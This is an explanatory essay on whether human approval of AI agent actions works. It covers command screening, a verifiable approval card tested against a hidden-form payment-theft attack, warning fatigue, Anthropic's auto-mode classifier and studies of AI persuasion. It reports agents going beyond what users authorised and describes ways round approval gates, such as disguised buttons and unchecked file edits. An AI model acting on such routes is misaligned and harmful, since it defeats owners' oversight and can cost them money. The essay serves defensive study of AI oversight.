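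No software can explain every possible command. Weng therefore requires only that the mediator label anything it can't analyse as uninspectable and never present it as safe. A prototype examined 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs. It identified a specific danger in 30%, marked 60% uninspectable and let 10% through without a warning. It also marked 87% of 28,798 everyday commands uninspectable, and a developer who saw that warning all day would soon stop reading it.

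All the misuses that got through involved programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. A longer list would produce fewer warnings but let more misuses through. Weng concludes that a mediator which only examines commands can't avoid this trade-off. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator and that a trusted screen exists, and providing both would be a large part of the work. The invoice firm is better placed than a software developer because it needs to recognise only a few kinds of action.

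### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built and tested a system of this kind for agents that operate a web browser. Suppose the thief's email links to a payment page he controls. The page has a single button, labelled "Save draft", which actually submits a hidden form that sends £4,800 to his account. When the agent tries to click it, the system does the following:

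1. It keeps the owner's typed instruction separate from everything on the page, which it marks as untrusted.
2. It reads the form behind the button and finds a transfer, an amount and the thief's account. The label makes no difference.
3. It compares these details with the owner's instruction, using fixed rules. It raises the risk level if she never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she only asked for information and the agent is about to submit something.
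4. It shows the details on a card in the browser's own frame, where the page can't alter them. A risky action gets a warning, and the default answer is "Deny".
5. If she approves, it checks the recipient and amount again as the form is sent, and stops if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested this on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. Without an approval step, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

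| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded, all models | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation, which repeats the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation was nearly useless, because a person who sees "Save draft" has no reason to object.

No people took part in the test, which is its main limitation. A simple rule stood in for the approver and refused every action that the card marked as risky. The 0% result therefore shows that the system detected every attack the agents attempted, but not that a real owner would have refused them. The agents attempted the harmful action in 76% of the attack trials with the card. If an owner had approved a quarter of those attempts, up to 19% of the attacks would have succeeded. Only two models ran all 24 scenarios, so the evidence for most of the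 models is also limited.

The card's rules don't fit the invoice firm very well either. The instruction "Pay invoices as they fall due" includes no recipient or amount, so the card would mark every invoice as risky. This didn't come up in the test because the legitimate tasks either had no outside recipient or used details the user had supplied. The firm would have to let the card check the supplier list as well as the instruction. And if the owner believed the thief's email and told the agent to pay the new account, the card would treat the payment as one she had requested.

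### Habit and trust in machines

Even an accurate description helps only if somebody reads it. People see so many warnings that they get used to them, which psychologists call habituation. The strength of this effect varies a lot. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, a third of Firefox's, and about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. People do heed some warnings, and a warning's design and the number of false alarms probably both affect whether they do.

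A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found this bias in both experts and beginners, and training and instructions didn't prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as when an owner approves payments between meetings.

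The best figures on approving agents' actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. An attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude shows them before it starts work.

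Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. At some point, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests.

These testers had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was about to promote an alternative to manual approval. People were more careful in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those whom the agent asked every time approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond their task (96 of 238). Each of them saw seven such actions, which may have kept them alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one. In the initial randomised sample, participants who wrote their own permission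 policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered each request.

Asking for confirmation is worthwhile in fewer cases when people catch few mistakes. In the earlier example of deleting old records with no backup, asking saved £20 on average and cost £5. If the owner caught only 13.6% of mistakes, asking would save £2.72 on average, which is less than it costs. Asking about a £4,800 payment to a changed account would still be worthwhile, because it would save about £33 on average.

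Each question also makes the next one less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions a day. If the system that asks five hundred times refers all five, a reviewer who catches 5% of them would stop one every four days on average. If the other system refers only four of them, a reviewer who catches 60% would stop more than two a day. These catch rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it shows how asking less often can prevent more harm.

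Users who get tired of questions may also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

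Anthropic's alternative is the classifier in auto mode, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action, and removes tool results so that text from third parties can't reach it.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so having them check whatever the classifier allowed would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

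Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of this difference may reflect who uses each mode and for what.

The classifier does worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It could easily make the same mistake about the thief's invoice, since the owner did tell the agent to pay invoices.

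*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because its classifier doesn't check edits to files within the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed anything. Of the actions that the classifier did check and should have blocked, it still missed 70.3%. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were unlike ordinary use, and they ran the test in April, before Anthropic's later improvements. But the file edits illustrate a general weakness of gates, which is that an agent may be able to get the same result through actions that nobody thought to check.

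Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its August article also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison (2026) would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation.

### An agent that argues its case

An approver may read every word of a request and still make the wrong decision because the agent is persuasive. The agent needn't have bad intentions. If it believes a thief's email asking for a payment, it may sincerely argue for the payment, and much more persuasively than the email did.

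Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute measured how persuasive current models are, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint first released in June 2026). In one study, AI systems and elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's minds about British policy issues. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

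The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across groups, the number of checkable claims per conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

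None of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions. The conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, much longer than most people spend on a payment request, and an owner has more reason to be careful with £4,800 than a survey participant has with £1. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared five to ten months later, but the effect only needs to last until the owner approves the payment, and the money is then gone.

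An approval request should contain a few facts from trusted software and little of the agent's argument for approval. Anthropic similarly removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input. This makes it harder for the agent to justify an unusual payment when it has a good reason. If the reason is that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, the request can include the phone system's record of the call.

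### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many policies allow a government to use a flawed or controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so wrongly.
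3. The policies therefore make an algorithm look safe without making it safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error, although she had little control over how the system worked.

The same thing could happen to the invoice firm. A vendor could require its customers to approve every payment and show them forty requests a month that all look the same. After the theft, the vendor could point out that the owner had tapped "Approve" and use a signed record to help prove it.

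Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight worked. The public could then review the agency's case.

Defenders of human review can argue that much of the evidence against it comes from badly designed reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them can take a break, change tasks or get more training. The paper also recommends that nobody review work they benefit from approving. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on paying invoices by five o'clock has a reason not to deny any.

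*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) makes similar suggestions for software teams, such as letting low-risk actions run, asking a human about risky ones and prohibiting some entirely. It also recommends that managers count supervision as part of the work. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did, so most teams would have trouble telling whether their approvals prevented anything.

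These proposals partly answer Green, because planted errors provide the kind of evidence he asks for. If the owner refused all 20 fake requests in a test, the approximation used earlier would put an upper limit of 15% on the share she misses. That limit isn't very reassuring for a ruinous action, and knowing that some requests are fake might make her unusually careful for a while. Even so, the test result is far better evidence than a policy stating that she reviews every payment.

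Green's argument is strongest against rules that put a person in charge of a judgement she can't check, such as whether a risk score is accurate. It is weaker against having an owner confirm a payment to a changed account, because this comes up twice a year and the owner can check the change with one phone call.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this requirement may achieve little because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary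 competence, training and authority, which covers much of the fourth condition for an effective confirmation.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each decision. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Two inattentive people can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it doesn't require the evidence Green wants.

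These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The invoice firm probably wouldn't benefit even then, because paying a company's bills isn't among the listed high-risk uses.

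### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known commitment to human confirmation concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

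The word "informing" matters because a president who makes the final decision may still depend on software to detect whether an attack is under way. The joint statement doesn't mention such software. A leader with only minutes to respond to a false warning would have full power to refuse but no independent view of the facts.

A human refusal may already have prevented a disaster of this kind. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported it as a false alarm. He knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. His reasons for doubt drew on knowledge from outside the system, and an officer who knew only what the screen showed would have had much less reason to doubt it.

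Since then, the two governments have mainly added ways to talk. In September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios and Reuters reported. The channel could help if an AI system caused a false alarm, but it wouldn't let either government inspect the other's command systems, so neither can verify that the other is keeping the 2024 commitment.
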